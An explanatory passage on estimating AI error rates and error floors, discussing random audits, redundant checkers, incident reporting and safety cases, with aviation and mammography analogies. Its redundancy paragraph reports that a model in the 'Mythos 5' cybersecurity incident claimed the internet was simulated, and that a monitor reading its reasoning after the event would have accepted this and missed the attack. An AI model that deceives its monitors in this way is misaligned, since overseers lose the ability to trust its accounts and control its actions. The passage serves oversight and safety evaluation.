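Random audits estimate the total error rate, including errors in cases nobody suspected. If the error rate is 0.1% and the auditor misses nothing, 1,000 audits a day will find about one error a day. This is enough auditing to track the overall rate over months, but far too little to find a one-in-a-million disaster. The auditor can measure the rate without knowing the floor, but needs to know the floor to work out how much of the rate a better model could remove.

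**Redundancy** helps less when the checkers make the same mistakes. In many breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, which helps most when they miss different tumours. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the cybersecurity incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's claim that the internet was simulated. Live monitors that can block actions caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A second checker is more useful if it doesn't rely on the monitored model's account of events.

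**Incident reporting** finds kinds of failure that nobody had planned to test for. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots report them promptly. The reports can't establish an error rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), OpenAI started an internal reporting process in September 2026, when it also disclosed six incidents. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, and OpenAI investigates failures of its safeguards whether or not they caused harm.

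**Safety cases** bring this evidence together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as organised, defensible arguments that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Under the November plan, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short.

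A safety case needs an upper limit on the harm from all errors, avoidable or not, so a measured error rate is more useful than an estimated floor. The floor becomes essential when the system misses its target and the developer has to decide what to do next. If the 80/20 task requires an error rate below 5%, no model can meet that target while answering every case from the original evidence, because the floor is 6.8%. Further training would waste money. The developer could instead order the second test, which lowers the floor to 3.9%, or let the model decline the ambiguous cases. But if the 6.8% was estimated from human disagreement and the true floor was 2%, a better model might have met the target.
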